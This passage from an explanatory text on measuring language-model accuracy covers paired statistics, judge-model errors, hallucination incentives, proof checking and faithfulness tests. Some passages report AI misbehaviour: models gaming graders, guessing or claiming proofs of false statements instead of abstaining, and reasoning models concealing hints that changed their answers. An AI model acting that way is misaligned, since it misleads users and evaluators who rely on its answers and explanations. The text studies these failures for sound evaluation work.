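HealthBench shows what a careful test for a single field involves. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The benchmark contains 5,000 realistic conversations, some synthetic and others written by people trying to make models fail. The users include both patients and clinicians. The physicians wrote 48,562 marking criteria covering qualities such as accuracy, appropriateness and safety.

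These conversations are much closer to real use than exam questions are. But OpenAI selected them for difficulty, so a clinic can't use the scores to estimate how often its own patients would receive a wrong answer. The total score also combines accuracy with other qualities, so the clinic would have to look at the accuracy criteria separately.

Length can also raise the score, because a longer response has more chances to satisfy the criteria. OpenAI now subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points for shorter responses. In the recalculated results OpenAI published with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-5 by 64.2 to 63.1 before this adjustment, but lost by 50.9 to 57.7 after it. GPT-5.1's responses were about 45% longer than GPT-5's. Like Arena.ai's adjustment for length, this one penalises useful extra text, and the adjusted score still doesn't measure accuracy.

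Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. By September 2026, OpenAI considered HealthBench close to the point where noise hides further progress among the strongest models. It recommended a successor, HealthBench Professional, which tests models on tasks that clinicians bring to them. Gains on the newer test had predicted gains on OpenAI's other held-out tests much better than gains on the original. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, up from 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while on the original HealthBench the gain was smaller, from 57.0 to 58.3.

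### Is a two-point gain real?

Suppose the insurer draws 400 prompts at random from customers' messages and tests its assistant on them before and after preference training. Accuracy rises from 71% to 73%.

| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before training** | 270 | 14 |
| **Wrong before training** | 22 | 94 |

Training corrected 22 answers and spoiled 14, a net gain of eight, or 2.0 points. The other 364 prompts don't favour either version. With $b$ corrected answers, $c$ spoiled ones and $n$ prompts, the standard error of the gain is

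$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,} = \frac{\sqrt{35.84}}{400} \approx 0.015$$

or 1.5 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gain, from about −0.9 to +4.9 points. If training were equally likely to correct an answer or spoil one, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 14 would occur about 24% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with a useful gain, no change or a small loss, though a large change in either direction is unlikely.

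Testing both versions on the same prompts makes the comparison much more precise. If the insurer had used two separate random samples of 400 prompts, the same accuracies would have given an interval from about −4.2 to +8.2 points, because one sample might have contained easier questions.

Suppose customers also compare the two responses to each prompt, with no ties allowed, and prefer the later version 60% of the time. The 95% interval for this win rate is 55% to 65%, so the preference is clear even though the gain in accuracy is not. Better accuracy can explain very little of this preference. Even if customers chose the right answer on all 36 prompts where exactly one version was right, those prompts would account for only 22 of the later version's 240 wins. It would still have won 218 of the other 364 comparisons, or 60%. On those prompts, both versions were right or both were wrong, so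 customers must have been responding to something other than whether the final answer was correct.

To plan a better test, the insurer needs the share of prompts on which correctness changes, $q$, and the smallest gain worth detecting, $\delta$. For an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5% significance level, the number of prompts is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(q - \delta^2)}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.09 - 0.0004)}{0.0004} \approx 1{,}760$$

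With only 400 prompts, the insurer has about a 27% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points, and the gain would have to be about 4.2 points for an 80% chance. Halving the gain the insurer wants to detect roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed, to about 7,050 for a gain of 1 point.

The figure of 1,760 is uncertain because the 9% rate of changed answers comes from only 36 prompts. If the true rate were 12%, the insurer would need about 2,340. The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, but five questions about the same policy are not, since a model that misreads one clause may get several wrong. If the changes in correctness within each group of five have a correlation of 0.2, the requirement rises from 1,760 by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2, or 1.8, to nearly 3,200.

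Running each prompt several times helps when a model's answers vary between attempts, but it can't replace a broader sample of prompts. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the test questions but not on the wider population, because chance also affects which questions were in the test. The insurer cares about future customers, so its interval has to allow for that chance variation, as the calculation above does.

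If the insurer added prompts in small batches and stopped as soon as the gain looked significant, each extra check would increase the risk of a false positive. A safer plan is to treat the 400 prompts as a pilot, fix the size of the next test in advance, then draw fresh prompts and analyse them once.

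## Marking final answers

The insurer's comparison rested on the assumption that all the answers had been marked correctly. How safe that assumption is depends on the kind of answer and on who or what marks it.

### Answers with a reference, a test or neither

To mark a short answer, a developer needs a reference answer and a rule for what counts as a match. A program can easily compare option letters or plain numbers, but free text is harder. "80 km/h", "eighty kilometres an hour" and "22.2 m/s" all answer the earlier train question correctly, yet an exact text match would accept only one of them. Many benchmarks therefore use a judge model to decide whether a response means the same as the reference. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists this procedure in its methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, for HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard questions. Because the judge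 is given the reference answer, its task is much easier than deciding from memory whether a response is true.

The reference answer can be wrong, or the question can have two good answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised questions that were ambiguous or contained errors when it updated its test of factual knowledge in October. The marking rules also have to cover responses that hedge between answers, such as "80 km/h, or possibly 85". If the judge accepts any response that mentions the right answer, a model can raise its score by listing several candidates.

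For code, a program runs the response against tests. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, and an attempt counts only if the result passes the task's tests. The verdict doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks, but it covers only the behaviour tested, as the two easy tests in the experiment by Wen and colleagues showed. The tests can also contain mistakes. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Terminal-Bench 4.1, which has the same tasks and updated checks.

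Some questions have no single right answer, such as whether a travel policy is worth its price for a weekend trip. The insurer can still mark the checkable claims in the response, such as the price and the list of exclusions, as right or wrong. For the recommendation, several qualified people could apply agreed criteria or compare responses without knowing which model wrote them. The insurer should report how often they disagreed, and shouldn't call their judgements a measure of accuracy.

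Combining several qualities in one score can hide what improved. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, rates models by comparing their documents in pairs. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 126 points higher overall than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, with gains of 120 points for quality of analysis and 293 for presentation. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 120-point lead means winning about 67% of comparisons, and a 293-point lead about 84%.

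A factual check can also override the other criteria. In a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, three judge models mark each document criterion by criterion. A document that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A long answer is usually partly right, so a single verdict doesn't show which parts are wrong. Claim-level checkers such as FActScore and VeriScore mark each claim separately. Each claim has to make sense alone, so "It lasts 30 days" has to become "Cancellation cover under this policy lasts 30 days". The checker may drop a word like "usually" when it extracts a claim, or its search for evidence may return last year's policy. A claim without supporting evidence may still be true, so it helps to count contradicted claims separately from unsupported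 ones.

The usual summary is precision, the share of claims that are right. Suppose a model makes ten claims before training, seven of them right, and five claims afterwards, four of them right. Precision rises from 70% to 80%, but the reader loses three true statements along with two false ones. The shorter answer is better if a false statement does more than one and a half times as much harm as a true one does good. That is probably the case for a customer deciding whether to pay for surgery abroad, but probably not for someone collecting ideas for a trip.

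Real models differ in this way too. Chen and colleagues found that the reasoning model QwQ-32B had a precision of 38.3%, against 51.4% for Qwen-2.5-32B, its counterpart without long reasoning. But QwQ-32B also made more supported claims per response (27.3 against 21.9), so a developer who saw only one of these measures would misjudge how the models differ.

Even together, the two measures can mislead if a model pads its answers with irrelevant facts, as in the Leon Wildes example. Chen and colleagues trained one model with rewards for precision and the number of supported claims, but not for relevance. It beat their main version on both measures, with a precision of 74.5% and 38.3 supported claims per response, but won only 36.9% of comparisons with the original model.

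VeriScore's own measure of completeness divides the number of supported claims by the median number of claims in responses to the same set of prompts. Chen and colleagues rejected it because it can exceed 100%, and because the median is a poor guide to what a full answer needs. A stricter method is to list the necessary facts for each prompt in advance. If a customer asks about a missed ferry, the insurer might require the response to state whether the policy covers it, the maximum payment and the deadline for claiming. A response that omits the deadline can have a precision of 100% and still cause the customer to lose the whole claim.

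Precision can't detect omissions, which matter in current models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a question-answering test in the company's coding index and was more likely to omit key facts.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

A model that doesn't know an answer can say so. Marking this the same as a wrong answer hides a large difference between models. LLMBase's *OpenAI language models hallucinate due to evaluation incentives research shows* gives OpenAI's results for two of its older models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column subtracts the percentage wrong from the percentage right.

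| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. It also gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that marking answers only as right or wrong helps hallucination persist. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with a 10% chance of being right about somebody's birthday earns 0.1 points on average by guessing, and zero by saying it doesn't know. They prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this rule, whatever the model's beliefs. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could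 give partial credit.

They trace the errors themselves to the earlier stage of next-word training. This training teaches regular patterns such as spelling well, but nobody can work out a birthday from a pattern. Under the assumptions of their theory, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach the model to abstain in these cases, but developers choose data, methods and models partly by benchmark scores, and a model that abstains more will usually score lower.

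The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the rule in the prompt. For a confidence threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose chance of being right is $c$ can then expect

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points if it answers. This is positive only when $c$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point. With 75% it costs three, and with 90% it costs nine. The insurer could set a high threshold for questions about medical cover and a lower one for questions about opening hours.

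A later experiment tested how the marking rule affects a developer's choices. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer SimpleQA. They also tried a safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Without a stated marking rule, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

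With the rule in the prompt, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero, where the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The models abstained more when the penalty was higher, but not enough: at penalties of three and nine points, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment shows that the marking rule can change which technique looks best. It involved no retraining, so the claim that benchmarks have shaped models' habits still rests mainly on the argument about incentives.

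A verifiable training reward of one for a right answer and zero for anything else favours guessing, just as a benchmark does. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) instead gave full reward for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. It reports that Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained, then did so on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a factual test, and that its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The model therefore answered about 18% of all the questions correctly and 27% incorrectly, giving far fewer wrong answers than before and slightly fewer right ones.

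A model that always abstained would get full marks under this reward, so something else in the training, such as the penalty for drifting from the original model, has to keep it answering. A smaller reward for abstaining avoids this problem. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could significantly reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

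### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience v1.1 asks 3,000 factual questions and gives the model no tools, so it can't look anything up. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The denominator leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. A rate of 59% therefore means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong. Artificial Analysis describes this as a tendency to guess, though some of the wrong answers may be errors the model would give with high confidence rather than guesses.

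The table compares these rates from autumn 2026 with the models' scores on the company's overall Intelligence Index. The top Index score is from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The Gemini models ran at high effort and the others at maximum effort. Figures marked "about" are calculated from published scores. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% right and had a net score (right minus wrong) of 67, so it got about 12% wrong.

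| Model | Overall index | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 | – | – | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 58% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | about 48% | about 2% | 4% |

The overall ranking is a poor guide to how much a model guesses. The top two models have the highest hallucination rates. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 are one point apart overall, but their rates are 11% and 50%. The hallucination rate makes up only 5% of the index, so if GPT-6.2 Astra cut its rate from 59% to 4% and nothing else changed, its overall score would rise by less than three points.

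The hallucination rate can't replace the other columns either. Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. The small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates, at 8%, but a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The rate also depends on the effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort.

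When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that an attempt that might fail is often useful in programming, whereas a made-up fact never is. So a developer can reasonably want a model to guess in one job and abstain in another. Reporting the shares of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and left unanswered lets readers apply whatever penalty suits the job.

### When the judge's mistakes change

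Preference training can change how often a judge accepts a model's wrong answers. The judge's mistakes may therefore affect two versions of the model differently, making a comparison between them unreliable.

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly both before and after training. The judge accepts 95% of right answers in both cases. Before training it also accepts 20% of wrong answers, and afterwards it accepts 40%, because the wrong answers have become more persuasive. Measured accuracy is

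$$m = pa + (1-p)f$$

where $p$ is true accuracy, $a$ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ is its false acceptance rate. Before training, this gives 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20, or 72.5%. After training, it gives 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40, or 78.5%. The developer sees a gain of 6 points although the model is no more accurate.

Solving for true accuracy gives the correction:

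$$p = \frac{m - f}{a - f}$$

Before training, the corrected figure is (0.725 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.70. After training, it is (0.785 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.70, so the false gain disappears. But if the developer validated the judge only on the original model and still uses a false acceptance rate of 20%, the corrected figure after training is 78%. This gives an apparent gain of 8 points, compared with 6 points without any correction. The developer therefore has to validate the judge again on responses from the trained model.

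That takes people who have the right answers and enough time to check responses against them. Suppose experts mark a random sample of 200 responses from the trained model and find 140 right and 60 wrong. The false acceptance rate is estimated from only the 60 wrong responses. Even if the judge has marked thousands of other responses, uncertainty about $a$ and $f$ leaves a 95% interval of about 8 points on either side of the corrected accuracy. The experts' marks alone give an accuracy of 70%, with an interval of about 6 points on either side.

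In this sample, the judge accepted 78.5% of responses and the experts 70%, so the judge overstated accuracy by 8.5 points. A better way to combine their marks is to subtract that difference from the judge's score on the full set, which narrows the interval to about 5 points either way. A judge this unreliable saves less expert work than its low cost suggests. The formula is more useful when the developer deliberately collects extra wrong answers to measure false acceptance, because the sample's accuracy then no longer represents the model's.

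### How judges go wrong on facts

Even tests that look objective often use language models to mark answers. Four of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in 2025 did so, and the team warns that these models may sometimes accept a confident wrong answer.

Benchmarks for judges measure such errors on responses whose quality is already known. In JudgeBench, the judge compares a right and a wrong response to the same question. GPT-4o did only slightly better than random guessing when the benchmark appeared in 2024. In most of RewardBench 2, released in 2025, a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Results from the two formats aren't comparable. If its errors were independent, a judge that prefers the right response to any single wrong one 90% of the time would pick it out of four only about 73% of the time.

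These benchmarks can help a developer reject a weak judge, but they can't supply $a$ and $f$ for the formula, because choosing between responses is a different task from accepting or rejecting a single one. The wrong responses also come from other models, which have not trained against this judge.

A judge model with web access can still get facts wrong. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave it misinformation, both before and after it published articles about those claims. A judge could make the same mistake even when the correct article is available online. For the insurer, giving the judge the relevant policy document is safer than letting it search the web.

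A judge may also favour responses that resemble its own, either because they contain the same errors or because of their style. A small difference in leniency can change a ranking. Suppose two models are both 70% accurate, and the judge accepts 95% of right answers from each. If it accepts 20% of wrong answers from the first model but 30% from the second, which belongs to the judge's own family, the models score 72.5% and 75.5% respectively. To check for this bias, a developer can have judges from different companies mark the same responses, then compare each judge's false acceptance rate for each model. Giving a judge the same wrong answer in several styles would show whether wording alone affects the verdict.

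Training on a judge's verdicts will probably make matters worse, because it rewards whatever the judge rates highly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement, but a score from such a grader couldn't show whether it is right.

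### What makes a check independent

Grading final answers with a different model from the one used in training avoids the problem that weakened the F-DPO results, but it may not be enough. Chen and colleagues used different models, but both training and evaluation followed VeriScore's procedure and relied on Google results, so a false claim that appears on many websites could pass both checks. They acknowledge that training may adapt a model to the quirks of one checking system.

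At a minimum, an independent check of accuracy should meet these conditions:

- The grader had no part in labelling the training pairs, supplying the reward or choosing the final version of the model.
- It works from evidence that the trained model did not write, such as an answer key, a source document or the result of running the code.
- It marks the versions from before and after training under the same fixed rules, without knowing which version wrote which response.
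- People with access to the correct answers have measured its errors separately on each version's responses, including enough fluent wrong answers to estimate false acceptance.
- The results include the shares right, wrong and abstained and, for long answers, the number of true claims and any necessary facts left out.

The second and fourth conditions matter most. A judge that works from memory may share the model's misconceptions even if it comes from another company. A judge from the same company may do very well if it compares each answer with a reliable key. Measuring a judge's errors is the only way to find out how well it does.

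Fixed rules matter because small changes in measurement can make a large difference when errors are rare. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed its published hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% within hours, and the rate for its predecessor from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the performance available to users. The new figures may well be more accurate, but they changed the reported reduction in hallucinations from roughly threefold to nearly fivefold. In October, Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 50% for Astra, which doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure because it leaves out every question the model answered correctly.

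## Checking whether explanations are valid

In the train example, response A reached the correct speed of 80 km/h by treating 15 minutes as 0.15 of an hour, and a check of only the final answer gives it full marks. A reader who only wants the speed isn't affected by the error, but anyone who copies the method for another journey will probably get a wrong answer. How often correct answers come with unsound explanations depends on the model, the difficulty of the problems and what graders count as an error.

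### Right answers with unsound reasoning

By 2022, the problem of correct answers with faulty reasoning looked manageable on school mathematics. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) reduced final-answer errors on GSM8K from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and the share of correct answers with a reasoning error from 14.0% to 3.4%. Reasoning improved much more than accuracy, so accuracy was still a poor guide to whether the reasoning was valid.

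Results were worse on competition problems. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collected solutions by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 problems with a definite answer. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience read the models' solutions alongside reference solutions and accepted the reasoning only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps. Three experts in turn reviewed each verdict.

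| Source of the problems | Problems | Right answer | Sound reasoning | Sound share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 88.1% | 47.5% | 53.8% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 31 | 41.9% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenMathReasoning, a public dataset | 56 | 92.9% | 53.6% | 57.7% |
| All | 146 | 80.1% | 39.7% | 49.6% |

About half the right answers were supported by sound reasoning, but none of the 13 right answers to IMO problems were. Guessing was a common flaw. A model might try a few small cases, spot a pattern and give the answer without proving that the pattern continues. The standard was strict and rejected even true claims if the solution didn't justify them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a similar result from 2025 for problems shortlisted for the IMO. Only 12.5%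 of the right answers from OpenAI's o1 came with a fully correct solution, and none of those from DeepSeek R1 did.

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) also found flawed reasoning behind many right answers, between 50% and 69% depending on the model. It examined 10,734 step-by-step responses from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The questions covered school mathematics, science and facts that the model had to combine. Three judge models gave each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong, and a response counted as flawed if its steps averaged below 0.8. This scoring makes the percentages harder to interpret.

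When step scores are averaged, a flaw lowers the score less in a longer explanation. A two-step explanation with one partial flaw scores 0.75 and fails. A six-step explanation with one completely wrong step scores 0.83 and passes, even if the conclusion depends on that step. Advani acknowledges that averaging can miss failures of the whole argument. The judges agreed with one another fairly well, but they may have made the same mistakes.

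Newer models appear to do much better. The 24 faulty explanations that Yeadon and colleagues found among 154 right answers came from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and most of the faults did little harm. Eight were in an approach the model later dropped or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that did not affect the conclusion. Only two right answers lacked a valid argument. One was about whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model correctly chose "down", but its argument was about the amplitude.

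The rate for these models is therefore 16% if any false step counts, and about 1% if only errors that undermine the conclusion count. Neither figure is directly comparable with the one from Guo and colleagues, because Yeadon and colleagues used physics problems and did not count a missing proof as an error if the claim was plausible.

### What current models can prove

Proof problems have no final answer to guess, so graders must judge the argument. Official graders at the 2026 IMO gave the system described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) 30 of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required. Four of its proofs earned full marks and the other two one point each. In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) compared models on the same six problems using audited scores. Every model with room to improve scored higher with their agent software, AutoFyn, than with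 its provider's coding agent. They developed AutoFyn, so they had an interest in the result.

Scores like these have made competition proofs less useful for comparing the best models. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, retired theirs because models had saturated them and might have seen the problems. In one replacement, they ask a model to try to prove a claim that a recent paper has refuted. A response gets 3 points for identifying the claim as false, 2 for admitting that it has no complete proof, 1 for silently proving something else, and 0 for claiming a proof. The grader doesn't have to follow the mathematics, because any claimed proof must be wrong.

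GPT-6 Astra never claimed to have a proof in its 168 responses to the August 2026 questions. It identified the claim as false in 77 and admitted that it couldn't prove it in the other 91. Other leading models are less reliable. Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8% on the October questions, whereas a model that always admitted failure would score 66.7%. At least 40% of Gemini 4 Argon's responses must therefore have scored 0 or 1, mostly for presenting a proof of the false claim or of an altered version.

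### Wrong answers with well-formed explanations

A tidy explanation is weak evidence that the reasoning is right. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without a short passage that looked relevant but wasn't needed (a red herring). A judge model with access to a worked solution marked the responses. The table covers responses to prompts that asked for an explanation.

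| Share of responses | Without red herring | With red herring |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning matches the worked solution | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Explanation given | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning shown | 85.9% | 84.6% |

The red herring reduced accuracy and correct reasoning by 12 to 13 percentage points, but the form of the explanations hardly changed. With the red herring, at least 35% of responses gave a wrong answer that followed from the reasoning shown (84.6% minus 49.1%). A reader who checks only that an explanation is present and consistent would accept all of these responses. If such readers label preference pairs, they will reward these responses as readily as those with valid reasoning.

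The judge may have marked down some valid reasoning because it differed from the worked solution. That would lower the scores in both columns, so the drop is more reliable than the scores themselves.

### Marking an explanation step by step

To find errors of substance, a grader can divide an explanation into steps, each with a single claim or calculation, and mark the first step that is false or doesn't follow from the earlier ones. Later steps often inherit an error, so counting every bad step would penalise a single slip several times. Yeadon and colleagues also marked the first false step because deciding which error did the most damage requires a second, less reliable judgement. One of the prompts in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) has a judge model stop at the first error and quote it, which lets a person check the complaint quickly.

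Graders need a rule for errors that a response later corrects. Under the rules of Yeadon and colleagues, trying conservation of energy and dropping it is exploration, but applying it incorrectly is an error even if the model then abandons it. A more lenient rule would give full marks to any solution that discards its wrong attempts and ends with a complete proof. A grader can apply either rule after recording the first false step, whether the response corrected it, and whether the conclusion depends on it. For most users, an error that the response openly corrects shouldn't make the final explanation invalid.

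The rubric must also specify how much detail an explanation needs. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses two standards. For olympiad solutions, a missing argument is a substantial fault unless a competent reader could easily supply it. For expert-level mathematics, the same gap is minor if the solution states the necessary claim, gives a coherent route to it, and there is no verified reason why that route fails. The same proof can therefore fail the first standard and pass the second. The travel insurer would face the same choice over a response that cites the clause on cancelled ferries but doesn't mention that no exclusion applies.

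At least two people who know the subject should mark a sample independently. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step where the error occurred. A developer can therefore report the share of faulty explanations with more confidence than the location of the faults. The annotators also marked whether each solution was coherent, but they chose the same mark 92% of the time, so the team dropped the question.

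High agreement can arise by chance if graders accept most explanations. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Two graders who each accept 80% of explanations would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time even if their verdicts were unrelated. If they actually agree 80% of the time, kappa is only 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. They should discuss the disagreements and clarify the rubric before marking the rest.

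### Testing a judge model with planted flaws

Expert marking is slow, so developers will want judge models to do some of it. They can test a judge by adding known flaws to sound explanations and counting how many it detects.

In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) took 720 mathematics solutions that had reached the right answer and changed one number in the middle of each, so that the surrounding steps no longer supported that number. Three judge models accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the original solutions, and 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered ones. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning hardly lowered acceptance either. The two larger judges became strict only when the final answer was wrong, and even then they were more lenient if the same wrong number appeared throughout the working.

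A single altered number in a very long solution might pass for a typing error, and the judges weren't the strongest models available. Yeadon and colleagues tested stronger judges on natural errors. Without an answer key, Claude Fable 5 flagged 73% of faulty solutions and only 4% of sound ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 97% of the faulty solutions, but also 92% of the sound ones. A test needs plenty of sound explanations as well as flawed ones, because otherwise a judge that rejects everything will appear accurate.

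An answer key helps a judge mark final answers but can distort its verdict on the reasoning. When Yeadon and colleagues supplied the right answer, the eight judges caught about 30 percentage points more of the faulty solutions with wrong answers, but did no better on faulty solutions with right answers. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, asked models to find faulty steps, and giving them the correct answer also made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons.

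A false key did more damage. The judges flagged a solution with a wrong answer 39 percentage points less often when the key matched that answer than when they had no key. They flagged sound solutions much more often when the key contradicted them, usually blaming a correct intermediate step. Faulty keys also occur in practice: Yeadon and colleagues judged 16 of the 99 reference answers they reviewed to be wrong or physically defective. It is therefore safer to have the judge mark the explanation without the key, and to mark the final answer separately.

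A developer could also have a language model write the flawed explanations. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to write answers with sound, incomplete or deliberately flawed explanations, then had each model judge its own work. They scored agreement between the writing and judging roles on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement averaged 0.66 for right answers with sound explanations. For right answers with flawed explanations, it averaged 0.58 and ranged from −0.05 for GPT-5 to 1.00 for GPT-4o.

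Low agreement could mean that the model failed to plant a flaw when writing or missed it when judging, so a qualified person has to confirm each flaw before the developer uses it to test a judge. High agreement does not guarantee quality either. Models that agreed with themselves more also tended to reproduce more of the clinical mistakes that physicians had identified, although this association disappeared within a single model.

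Requiring several verdicts to agree reduces false acceptance, but it can also reject many good proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* tested its verifiers on 300 proofs, using a jury of three other models as the standard. Requiring eight unanimous verdicts from its strictest verifier let through 4.5% of the bad proofs. Adding eight from a second verifier and requiring all 16 to agree reduced this to 1.1%, but also rejected 81% of the good proofs. One proof that passed was still completely wrong, and an explicit counterexample refuted it.

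Judges can also make the same mistakes. The team's verifier and the separate jury both scored the proofs submitted at the IMO at about 32 points in total, compared with the official 30, because both gave too much credit to the same two proofs. The checking procedure matters as well as the number of verdicts. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) reports that a structured procedure reduced one judge's false acceptances of written proofs by a factor of up to 2.5.

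### Reporting accuracy and validity together

Suppose qualified graders mark a model's responses to 200 prompts for both the final answer and the explanation.

| | Valid explanation | Invalid explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 110 | 50 | 160 |
| **Wrong answer** | 6 (mostly valid) | 34 | 40 |

Accuracy is 80% (160 of 200 responses). Of the 160 right answers, 110 (69%) have a valid explanation, so only 55% of all responses pass both checks, with a 95% interval from about 48% to 62%. The six wrong answers with "mostly valid" explanations are like response B in the train example, which has one division error. A strict grader would move them to the next column, since valid steps from true premises can't lead to a false conclusion.

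The full table is especially useful for comparing versions of a model. If the version before preference training gave 140 right answers, 105 of them with valid explanations, training raised accuracy from 70% to 80% but raised the share of responses that passed both checks only from 52.5% to 55%. If a judge model did the marking, the developer also has to correct for the judge's errors on each version, as with final answers.

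### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Faithfulness needs separate tests, in which researchers change a hint or a step and examine how both the answer and the explanation respond.

One test is to ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Chen, Benton and colleagues ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

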